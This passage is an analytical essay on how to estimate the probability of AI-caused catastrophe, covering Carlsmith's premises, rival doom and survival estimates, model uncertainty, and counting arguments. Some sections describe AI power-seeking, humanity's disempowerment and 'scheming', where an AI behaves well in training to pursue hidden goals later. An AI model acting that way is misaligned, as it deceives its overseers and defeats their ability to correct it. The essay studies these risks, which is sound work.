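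He still thinks the method is usually a good one. Businesses use it to estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something, by multiplying the share who click on a product by the share of those who then pay. He says this works much better than guessing the overall figure. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, commented that its top forecasters split up questions all the time. But a shop can count the customers it loses at each step, and tournament forecasters find out whether they were right. Someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover gets neither kind of feedback, and these examples don't show that splitting a question works without it.

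Other commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages without saying which number is wrong. Yudkowsky dismissed Kaufman's estimate this way. The chain rule is a theorem, so a critic has to show either that a particular probability is too low or that the outcome doesn't need a particular stage. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in stages, which goes too far, because people who refuse to split a question still have to answer it, and an overall impression can be biased too.

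### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. He asked whether, by 2070, such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

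| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
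| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce a rise of that size, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%. Carlsmith knew his estimate was unstable. Low-end and high-end inputs gave him results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

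Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report's reasoning but called 5% "much too low". Bensinger, also commenting on the report, suspected that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought 5% was as bold an estimate as 95%, and asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to say that catastrophe was likely.

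Carlsmith answered that he took the worry seriously but that it had little force on its own, and that people had to look at the evidence for the particular danger. He said he would raise his estimate if, for example, a body of experts as established as climate scientists reached a much higher one using models of similar quality, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead predicted this one. This fairly answers Bensinger's question, although a new technology could be very dangerous without anyone ever having this kind of evidence about it.

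Another commenter in the same discussion argued that 95% is a bolder estimate than 5%, because most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen. Any reason to expect this one must therefore come from the argument for it. The commenter added that when a single cause would make several stages go the same way, estimating that cause directly is better than working through the stages. This is probably the most useful advice in the dispute, and Soares's case depends on it.

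In the report, Carlsmith accepts that he may have treated the premises as less connected than they are, and that a reluctance to give high probabilities may have lowered his total. He also accepts that catastrophe could come even if a premise fails. For example, someone without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He adds a percentage point or two for such cases. In the discussion of the draft, he allowed for a larger share, doubting only that these cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would double to 10%.

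Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises to see whether the number of premises was driving the result. He gave 65% to such systems being possible and affordable, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then disempowering humanity. These multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as before. But he already knew his first answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. A better check would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one. Carlsmith also notes that shortening an argument can hide how many things have to happen.

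### The 2.6% estimate

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a more optimistic estimate in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he thought there was a 70% chance that ordinary training would prevent catastrophic misalignment, and if it didn't, a 70% chance that better alignment methods would. If those failed too, he gave 60% to people noticing a near miss and shutting the systems down, and after that 20% to the AI being unable to defeat humanity. Doom happens only if all five fail:

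0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He didn't find this reassuring, and wrote that AI was much more likely than a car accident to kill his readers. He also put the chance that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. But he thought the number of doubtful steps counted heavily against being nearly certain of doom. Even someone who gives a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of five stages gets only a 59% chance of doom.

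Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate has all three of the faults Yudkowsky describes. Bentham's Bulldog had already said that each number assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms answered that stating this assumption doesn't ensure the numbers reflect it. The second 70%, for better alignment methods, is the most worrying. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so he should now be less hopeful about the other methods. People in a world where the earlier safeguards have failed may also be worse at noticing trouble. If we lower that 70% to 30%, and his 60% for a shutdown to 40%, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 9%.

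Harms also objects to judging each stage by general caution, or what Bentham's Bulldog called taking "the outside view on each step". Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 and so on for a hundred years, and cautiously says 99% each time. Together, those answers imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This caution makes whichever outcome the forecaster has divided into stages look improbable, as it did with Trump's nomination and does here with human survival.

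His list of missing routes includes a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage while most other AIs behave well, and a gradual loss of power to machines that outcompete people. The five stages may cover some of this if read broadly. Harms has a stronger point about the first stage, which includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. The book's claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so the chance that nobody does is no objection to it. But dropping that stage raises the estimate only to 2.9%.

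Even so, 90% at each of five stages yields only 59% overall, and reaching 90% overall requires about 98% at each stage. Yudkowsky is right that such numbers can be correct even when they sound arrogant. Trump's odds late in the race were high because he had already won votes and delegates, which anyone could count. Harms says his own side's pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them. That is some evidence, but it is hard to pass on, and Harms thinks a non-expert who became as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares just from reading their book would be making a mistake.

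### Soares's list and its common cause

In his 2022 post, Soares reverses the argument by listing things that must go right for humanity to survive. There must be a way to use early AGI to keep the world safe, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer needs enough time to build the system carefully, and governments must not get in the way. Researchers must solve the technical alignment problem, and the developer must be run well enough to use the result for good. If each of these has only a modest chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is tiny.

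This is the method Silver applied to Trump, now applied to survival, and Soares anticipated the objection. He conceded that the items are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also conceded that some items can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make coordination unnecessary. He answered that they share one cause, humanity's competence. He thought the American government showed how much competence to expect when it stopped private laboratories from testing for Covid.

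A common cause can matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose survival requires five things to go right, and there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be competent about AI. If it is competent, each thing has a 90% chance of going right; otherwise, each has a 20% chance. The overall chance for each thing is then 27%, and multiplying five of those puts the chance of survival at about one in 700. The correct answer is about 6%, some forty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case where humanity is competent.

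Soares drew the same lesson, saying that listing more problems could not push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. Strictly, this is true only if a competent humanity would be practically certain to manage everything on the list. In the example, going from five items to ten lowers the chance of survival to 3.5%.

The concession makes Soares's argument more honest, but it also means that his 90% depends mainly on one judgement about how people will behave and little on the length of his list. The government that blocked private Covid tests also bought vaccines that Americans were receiving within a year of the outbreak. Since competence can vary this much within one crisis, it is hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure how competently people will handle AI. Soares would reply that the vaccine makers were solving a familiar type of problem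 and could test their product before relying on it.

### Does survival need one thing or all of them?

Cappelen and colleagues also start from survival, but their argument has a different structure. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might lead it to spare us, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these is enough, so doom requires all four to fail. The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog has the same structure.

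The shape of the argument can greatly change the answer. Suppose five helpful developments each have an independent 50% chance of happening. If any one of them would save humanity, the chance of doom is 3%. If humanity needs all five, it is 97%. Someone could move from one figure to the other without changing their estimates for alignment research, treaties or any other development, just by changing their mind about whether one is enough or all are needed.

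A permanent worldwide ban would save humanity even if no one solved alignment, but a twenty-year ban would only give researchers more time, so humanity would need both the ban and the research. Harms says MIRI's greatest hope is for a temporary ban. Cappelen and his co-authors consider risks over thousands of years, and a ban that is enough by itself is much less plausible over that span. Their claim that "any one is enough" is therefore logically correct, but only because they define each route as complete, and a complete route is less likely than a partial one.

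The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne may have missed some ways to survive. Aligned AIs might keep misaligned ones in check, for example. In their replies to critics, they agree to add this as a fifth route to survival. They also accept Dung's general point that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, while methods that estimate the routes to disaster directly may give a lower bound. But their figure is an upper bound only if the probabilities they do include are right. Someone who overestimates the chance of alignment can miss several ways to survive and still put the risk too low.

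They don't think they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a better party. The list could be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have often seen friends miss parties, but nobody has seen what happens to a species that builds something smarter than itself.

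### How people judge compound events

Psychologists have tested how well people judge the chance that all of several events will happen, or that at least one will, when the right answer is known. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose which of two events to bet on. Most preferred drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, to drawing red once from a bag that was half red, although the run of seven has only a 48% chance. They also preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They seem to have kept their estimates too close to the probability of each individual draw, and so overrated the chance of seven reds in a row and underrated the chance of at least one.

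These differences are only two percentage points, so the bets were almost equally good, but people's mistakes leaned the same way. People judging unaided overestimate the probability of outcomes that need many things to happen. Splitting such an outcome into stages is a reasonable way to correct for this, though Yudkowsky warns that it can push the estimate too low.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked some of the 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, since it is one way for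 the first to happen. But the typical estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. A vivid account of how an AI escapes, earns money and builds a weapon may likewise persuade readers more than the bare claim that AI will win, even though the account is less likely to come true.

Splitting an outcome into alternatives also raises its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students how likely it was that a death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. With seven categories, the total was 127%. Naming a possibility brings it to mind, and people give too little weight to possibilities they haven't thought of.

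So an author can push a reader's estimate in either direction by choosing what to list. Listing ways AI could kill everyone makes doom seem likelier, while listing ways humanity could be saved makes survival seem likelier. A chain of required steps makes its conclusion seem less likely if the reader gives the steps overly cautious probabilities and multiplies them. These experiments show which way to expect a mistake but not how large it will be, because none of them used questions like those about AI, where people have no marbles to count and no death statistics to check.

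### Adding up both sides

A reader can check for this bias by estimating the probability of doom by a given date from the steps doom would require, then separately estimating the probability of survival to that date from the steps survival would require. The two probabilities should add to one.

Suppose a reader accepts six premises for doom at 70% each, which gives 12%, and five requirements for survival at 70% each, which gives 17%. These add up to only 29%, although one of the two outcomes has to happen. The other 71% covers cases where at least one premise for doom and at least one requirement for survival fail. The chance of doom is 12% if people survive in all of those cases and 83% if they survive in none, so the reader has to estimate how often they would survive. Simply scaling both figures up until they total 100% would be a mistake, because the missing cases may mostly go one way.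 Listing alternative routes to each outcome tends to cause the opposite problem, a total above 100%.

This only works if the two estimates are made separately. Carlsmith wrote positive versions of his argument, which imply about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. That matches his 5% chance of catastrophe, but each positive number is 100% minus the corresponding negative one, so the two totals had to add up to 100%. Asking people for a single overall figure on each side doesn't help much either. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for an event and its opposite usually add up to about 100%, even though the same people contradict themselves when the event is divided into parts.

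Making each side use the other's list is more revealing. To keep his estimate of doom at 2.6%, Bentham's Bulldog would have to assign a probability of about 99.5% to each of five requirements like those on Soares's list, or explain why humanity can do without some of them. To keep his at 90%, Soares would have to give each of the four survival routes less than a 3% chance on average, assuming the others had failed. Both men might accept those numbers, but if either hesitates, his overall estimate depends partly on how he divided the question.

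## The chance that the reasoning itself is mistaken

A reader could divide the question into sensible stages, give each a careful probability and still be wrong because of an unnoticed mistake. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a whole way of reasoning is right, as opposed to doubt within it. It matters most for people with very high or very low credences, because even a modest chance that their reasoning is wrong can be more important than the probability it gave them.

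### What a calculated risk leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors can only estimate how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

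This is the law of total probability again, but "not A" now includes sources of error outside the listed premises, such as a programming bug or an undiscovered law of nature. P(X given not A) is the fallback credence, the probability you would assign to the catastrophe if the argument turned out to be flawed.

In the paper's example, the report looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

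The paper acknowledges that the formula applies to its own argument too. If there is a 90% chance that this argument is mistaken and that readers should take such reports at face value, the total falls to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout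 killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Rates of failure are harder to find than examples. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, since many flawed papers stay in print. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong perhaps 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives can depend on the dose.

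None of these rates applies directly to arguments about AI. Most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, so 11% is too high as a rate of false conclusions. But the retraction figures come from research that other scientists can check by repeating it, and nobody can check an argument about the arrival of superintelligence that way. The chance that a long argument of this kind contains a serious flaw is probably much higher than one in a thousand.

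The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. That analysis had about thirty steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed.

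Ord and colleagues say that a 0.3% chance of a flaw would easily overshadow the risk estimate, a limit of two in a billion. But the two numbers measure different things. The chance of a flaw has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that second chance is one in a million, possible errors would add three in a billion to the risk, about as much as the original limit. If it is one in a thousand, they would add three in a million.

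The safety argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. They argued that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody on a destroyed planet would be around to notice. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion apparently held even though the argument for it was unsound.

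The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised similar fears about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Nobody's reasoning about new physics is reliable enough to justify that figure as the overall probability of disaster. Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings gives better grounds for confidence because it offers further arguments in case the first one fails. Small black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would endanger the Earth only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't. Even if they could, any that grew fast enough to be dangerous would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

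Backups of this kind make it less likely that everything fails together, provided they don't share a weak assumption. Even so, Ord and colleagues wanted more work on the fallback. They calculated that if the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

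### Inside and outside the argument for doom

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same gap as one between confidence inside an argument and confidence outside it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a one-in-a-billion chance of losing, so confidence inside the model is almost total. But programmers make serious mistakes, and website staff mix up candidates, far more often than once in a billion times. Someone who knows only the model's result should therefore be much less sure that the incumbent will win.

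In these examples doubt raises the probability of an unlikely event. Ord and colleagues note that it works the other way for events that an argument makes almost certain. For instance, if an argument puts doom at 99%, a reader who trusts the argument at 80% and has a fallback credence of 10% gets:

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 81%

With a fallback of 90%, the same reader gets 97%. The table shows how the answer changes with the fallback and how much trust in the argument a reader needs to reach 90% or 95% overall.

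| Fallback credence in doom | P(doom) with 80% trust | Trust needed for 90% | Trust needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | none | 56% |

Making the argument more conclusive hardly raises the overall probability of doom. Suppose we are 80% confident that the argument is sound and put the chance of doom at 20% if it isn't. Raising the probability of doom within the argument from 99% to 100% then only moves the total from 83% to 84%. Someone who wants to justify 95% has to show either that the argument is very unlikely to be flawed or that doom is likely even if it is.

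Probably no one can show that the argument is 95% likely to be sound. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his earlier case had overlooked the route AI research took, and he has no long record of similar arguments that turned out right. The dispute over very high estimates therefore depends largely on the fallback, which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is mistaken. Two people could agree about every step of the argument, and about how likely it is to contain a mistake, and still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 81% and 97%.

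### Englander's question to Yudkowsky

In a footnote to its list of basic reasons to expect ruin, MIRI reproduces a conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI risk researcher Aryeh Englander. Englander said he thought he understood the main arguments but couldn't see why some people were so sure of them. Yudkowsky answered that one cannot "milk uncertainty for a chance of good outcomes", because to reach a good outcome you have to know where you are steering, as you do when you launch a rocket to the Moon. He added that if people can't tell whether he or Christiano is right, that is another sign of doom, because civilisations that survive would understand the problem better and make faster progress.

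Englander accepted that more uncertainty *within* Yudkowsky's picture of the world needn't lower the risk. If survival depends on precise steering, not knowing how to steer doesn't make it more likely. But he asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure of that picture when other researchers had different ones, most of which implied much less danger.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how likely a rocket is to land safely on target if you have a theory that it will explode and are also very unsure how rockets work. A safe landing is not very likely. This is a good argument for a high fallback credence, because finding a mistake in one explanation of why a rocket will explode doesn't help it reach the Moon.

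But Englander pointed out that under some theories the rocket won't explode, and under others building AI shouldn't be compared to launching a rocket at all. He cited Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky years earlier, as someone who rejects the comparison. If the comparison is wrong, the poor prospects of badly understood rockets are irrelevant, and Yudkowsky loses his reason for a high fallback estimate as well as his argument.

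The overall chance of doom depends on how we divide our doubt about the argument. If we again place 80% trust in the argument for a 99% chance of doom, the remaining 20% covers two kinds of mistake. We can assume a 95% chance of doom for mistakes that leave the rocket comparison intact, and a 20% chance if the comparison itself is wrong. Splitting the doubt evenly between them gives a total of 91%. The total is 83% if all the doubt concerns the comparison and 98% if none of it does. Yudkowsky's analogy gives no basis for dividing the doubt, because it rests on the assumption that the comparison is sound.

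He next asked Englander to imagine people trying to build the first flying machine. They have missed basic obstacles to stable flight that Englander can see, and they have wildly different theories about why it should be easy. He asked whether recruiting more optimists, each with a new theory and some chance of being right, could make the machine fly. Englander answered that you can be nearly certain the machine won't fly only if you are very sure that your model is right and theirs are wrong. Englander agreed that one shouldn't simply add up random people's optimistic theories, and that each theory needs a weight.

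More optimists about flight can be evidence about how well you understand the aerodynamics, if their theories are any good, even though they can't change the aerodynamics. In the 1890s, a sceptic could have found a serious fault in almost every aircraft design and still been wrong to give a 95% chance that nobody would fly by 1910.

Yudkowsky's final point was that every doomed world contains people who say it isn't doomed, so anyone who becomes more hopeful on hearing them could never notice that things had become really bad. He is right that the mere existence of these people shouldn't change anyone's estimate if they would exist whether or not the world was doomed, since the likelihood ratio is then 1. But that leaves a person's existing doubts unchanged, and Englander wanted to know why Yudkowsky had so few to begin with. The same is true of alarm, since people also become alarmed about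 harmless technologies. How much disagreement should change someone's estimate depends on whether the people who disagree have good arguments or good track records, which Yudkowsky's point doesn't address.

His view that confusion is a sign of doom has a similar weakness, because it assumes that survival requires understanding. Engineers built useful steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat, though many boilers exploded in that time. A pessimist may reply that with a superintelligence we would not get a second chance after a failure. That fear is reasonable, but it is part of the same argument that might be mistaken.

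Bensinger offers a reason for a high fallback that depends less on theories of superintelligence. In the main text of the same MIRI article, he says that complex software usually goes wrong in ways its makers didn't expect, and that unpleasant surprises are much more common than pleasant ones. He thinks this would justify great concern about any new software that had to work reliably, even without the specific problems of AGI. This evidence could still hold if the doom argument is mistaken, and it supports a high probability that early systems will malfunction. But predicting extinction also requires a claim about how bad the malfunction will be, and nobody has ever seen a software failure on that scale.

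### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Some optimists also draw comfort from ignorance. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that nobody could foresee the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI, so we should go ahead. Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. Alexander calls it the safe uncertainty fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

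He compares it to seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approach the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect or find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as buying uranium, converting us to their religion or killing everyone, and giving each a 1% chance assumes that they are all equally likely. Doubling the length of the list would also halve the estimated chance that the aliens want to kill everyone.

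Perhaps Cowen meant that events almost never kill all of humanity, so we need strong evidence before expecting one to. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on which past events you count. None of roughly a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. But by his count, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a rate of about 100%. The second history is cruder than he makes it sound, since ancestral species can also change gradually into their descendants. But his objection doesn't depend on its accuracy, because his point is only that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument.

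Cowen makes a better point, which Alexander quotes but doesn't discuss. It is easier to explain how something might be destroyed than how everything will keep working, so people who keep arguing about the future may talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to trust a persuasive doom argument less, but not a reason for a low fallback credence.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance is that if you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance. That works for a single meaningless sentence, but it can give contradictory answers in other cases. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the example of a book whose colour you don't know. It is either red or not red, so you might give red a 50% chance. The same reasoning would give black and blue 50% each, and the three chances would add up to 150%. Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI. He puts the chance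 of extinction at 33%, and says anyone who departs from 50% has to make a specific case.

### Whether ignorance favours doom

Yudkowsky gave Englander an argument for the opposite conclusion from Cowen's. The less we can trust arguments about the future, he said, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random configuration, and almost no such configuration contains humans. If this argument worked, the fallback credence would be close to 100%, and a mistake in the doom argument would hardly matter. Yudkowsky offered it only as an "intuition pump" and said it wasn't fully valid.

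You can be confident that your kettle will still be in your kitchen tomorrow, even though almost none of the possible arrangements of the kitchen's atoms include a kettle. Tomorrow's arrangement starts from today's rather than being picked at random, and most things stay where they are unless something moves them. Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would rearrange matter on an enormous scale for its own purposes. But his argument would then depend on claims about what AI will be able to do and what it will want, which are exactly the claims that might be wrong.

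Counting possibilities yields probabilities only if we know how much weight to give each one. The principle of indifference says to weight them equally when there is no reason to favour any, but there are many ways to divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and you draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one third if you choose the line's two ends at random, one half if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and one quarter if you choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. Each method treats its own possibilities equally, and "at random" doesn't specify which method to use.

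The same thing happens with the four routes to survival that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe. Treating each route as a coin toss puts the probability of doom at 6%. Treating doom and survival by each route as five equally likely outcomes puts it at 20%, and treating doom and survival as equally likely puts it at 50%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that indifference about their model should lead to a higher probability of doom than one might first think, because of how the model's layers are related. He also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. All three figures come from treating uncertainty as if it were risk.

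This doesn't mean people can avoid having a credence. A critic of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* asked its author to imagine living in a world that superintelligence couldn't affect, and being offered a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone in our world and costs one cent if it does. Accepting the bet would reveal something about a person's probabilities. The author agreed, but said he might refuse bets at close to even odds. A person can therefore rule out some probabilities while still being unsure which one to use.

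### Counting the goals an AI might have

Some arguments for misalignment count goals instead of arrangements of matter. Carlsmith discusses one about "scheming", where an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. An AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, but only a few goals would make an AI behave well for the right reasons. So there are "more" possible schemers that score well in training, and all else equal, we should expect training to produce one.

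Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network trained on examples can either generalise, finding a pattern that also works on new cases, or overfit, matching the examples but getting new cases wrong. There are far more ways to overfit. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost none of the possible ways to answer the rest get even half of them right. By this counting, the network should fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise.

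The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more wrong answers. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better, even though bad solutions exist. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones, and these often lie close to the good networks found by ordinary training. So ordinary training evidently doesn't produce a random sample of the networks that fit the data.

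The parody defeats any argument that simply counts possible behaviours, but several critics replied that nobody should count that way. Training adjusts a network's settings, and a simple rule corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. If we count settings, or weight each rule by its simplicity, we can predict that networks will generalise. The critics think this method still favours bad goals, because many possible goals are at least as simple as "be helpful" and very few of them are good for people.

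One participant wondered what counting the possible goals still adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Your confidence depends on how strongly the evidence favours the right answer, however many wrong answers there are. The same participant added that the simplest goal may not be the one developers want, so dropping the count doesn't make alignment easy.

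An experiment he cited partly supports each side. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, which is the kind of wrong goal that pessimists expect. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem, although countless other wrong goals would still have fitted the data. A critic objected that this AI was far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so more varied examples might not expose it. That objection fairly limits what the experiment shows, and it shifts the dispute from how many goals there are to how training shapes capable systems, which researchers can study.

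Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, which is more than their argument needs. If all you know is that one of 300 passengers on a train stole a watch, it is sensible to divide your suspicion equally among them, rather than be 50% sure that it was the man in seat 12, because you know that a passenger did it. Belrose and Pope consider a rule from the philosopher Michael Huemer that would explain cases like this by allowing indifference only about causes, not about their effects. They answer that an AI's goals don't cause its behaviour, since "goal" is just a convenient label for patterns in what it does. That description may fit some systems better than others, and nobody yet knows how the most capable ones will work inside.

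Two years later, a similar dispute under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* ended closer to agreement. A critic said that almost any reasonable weighting would make friendly goals rare unless someone built in a preference for them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". He pointed out that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would probably produce something without legs. Evolution produces legs anyway because they are useful, but we don't know how hard it would be to make training favour "don't kill us" as reliably.

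The critic had already granted most of this. He said, using numbers invented on the spot, that a superintelligent network chosen at random would have an almost infinitesimal chance of being friendly, that starting from a model trained on human text might raise this to about 20%, and that further training might bring it to 50%. If training can improve the odds that much, we can learn almost nothing about the result from the initial count. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the further it was from how developers actually train AI.

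*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deploying an agent that it won't seek power. This is a reason to doubt very low estimates, but it is far from enough to justify very high ones.

Belrose and Pope reject the main arguments for scheming and put the chance that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But showing that the arguments for a claim are bad doesn't make the claim 99.9% likely to be false, and they give only brief reasons to think that training works against scheming. Someone who is 90% confident in their reasoning, and would otherwise put the chance of scheming at 20%, should arrive at about 2%. To stay below 1%, that person would have to be more than 95% confident in it. A reader with a 20% fallback would need about as much confidence in the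 doom argument to reach a P(doom) of 95%.

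## What expert disagreement and forecasting records show

Readers unsure how far to trust the doom argument might look at what informed people think of it. In December 2024, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey, the fourth Grace has led since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 10% replied. The team analysed 1,580 responses, after removing people it had invited by mistake, and published the results in September 2026.

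### What AI researchers say

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher put the chance of disaster at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and that the mean was 18.3%. The question's 2023 wording, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers in the newer survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He wonders what a non-expert is supposed to do with a field that "can't agree on anything".

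Most of the researchers surveyed do not think doom is close to certain. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance of doom at 10% or more, 26% put it at 25% or more, and the mean estimate was 18.2%. The mean would have been higher if more than about 14% of them had answered 90% or above, so at least six in seven gave a lower figure than Soares did.

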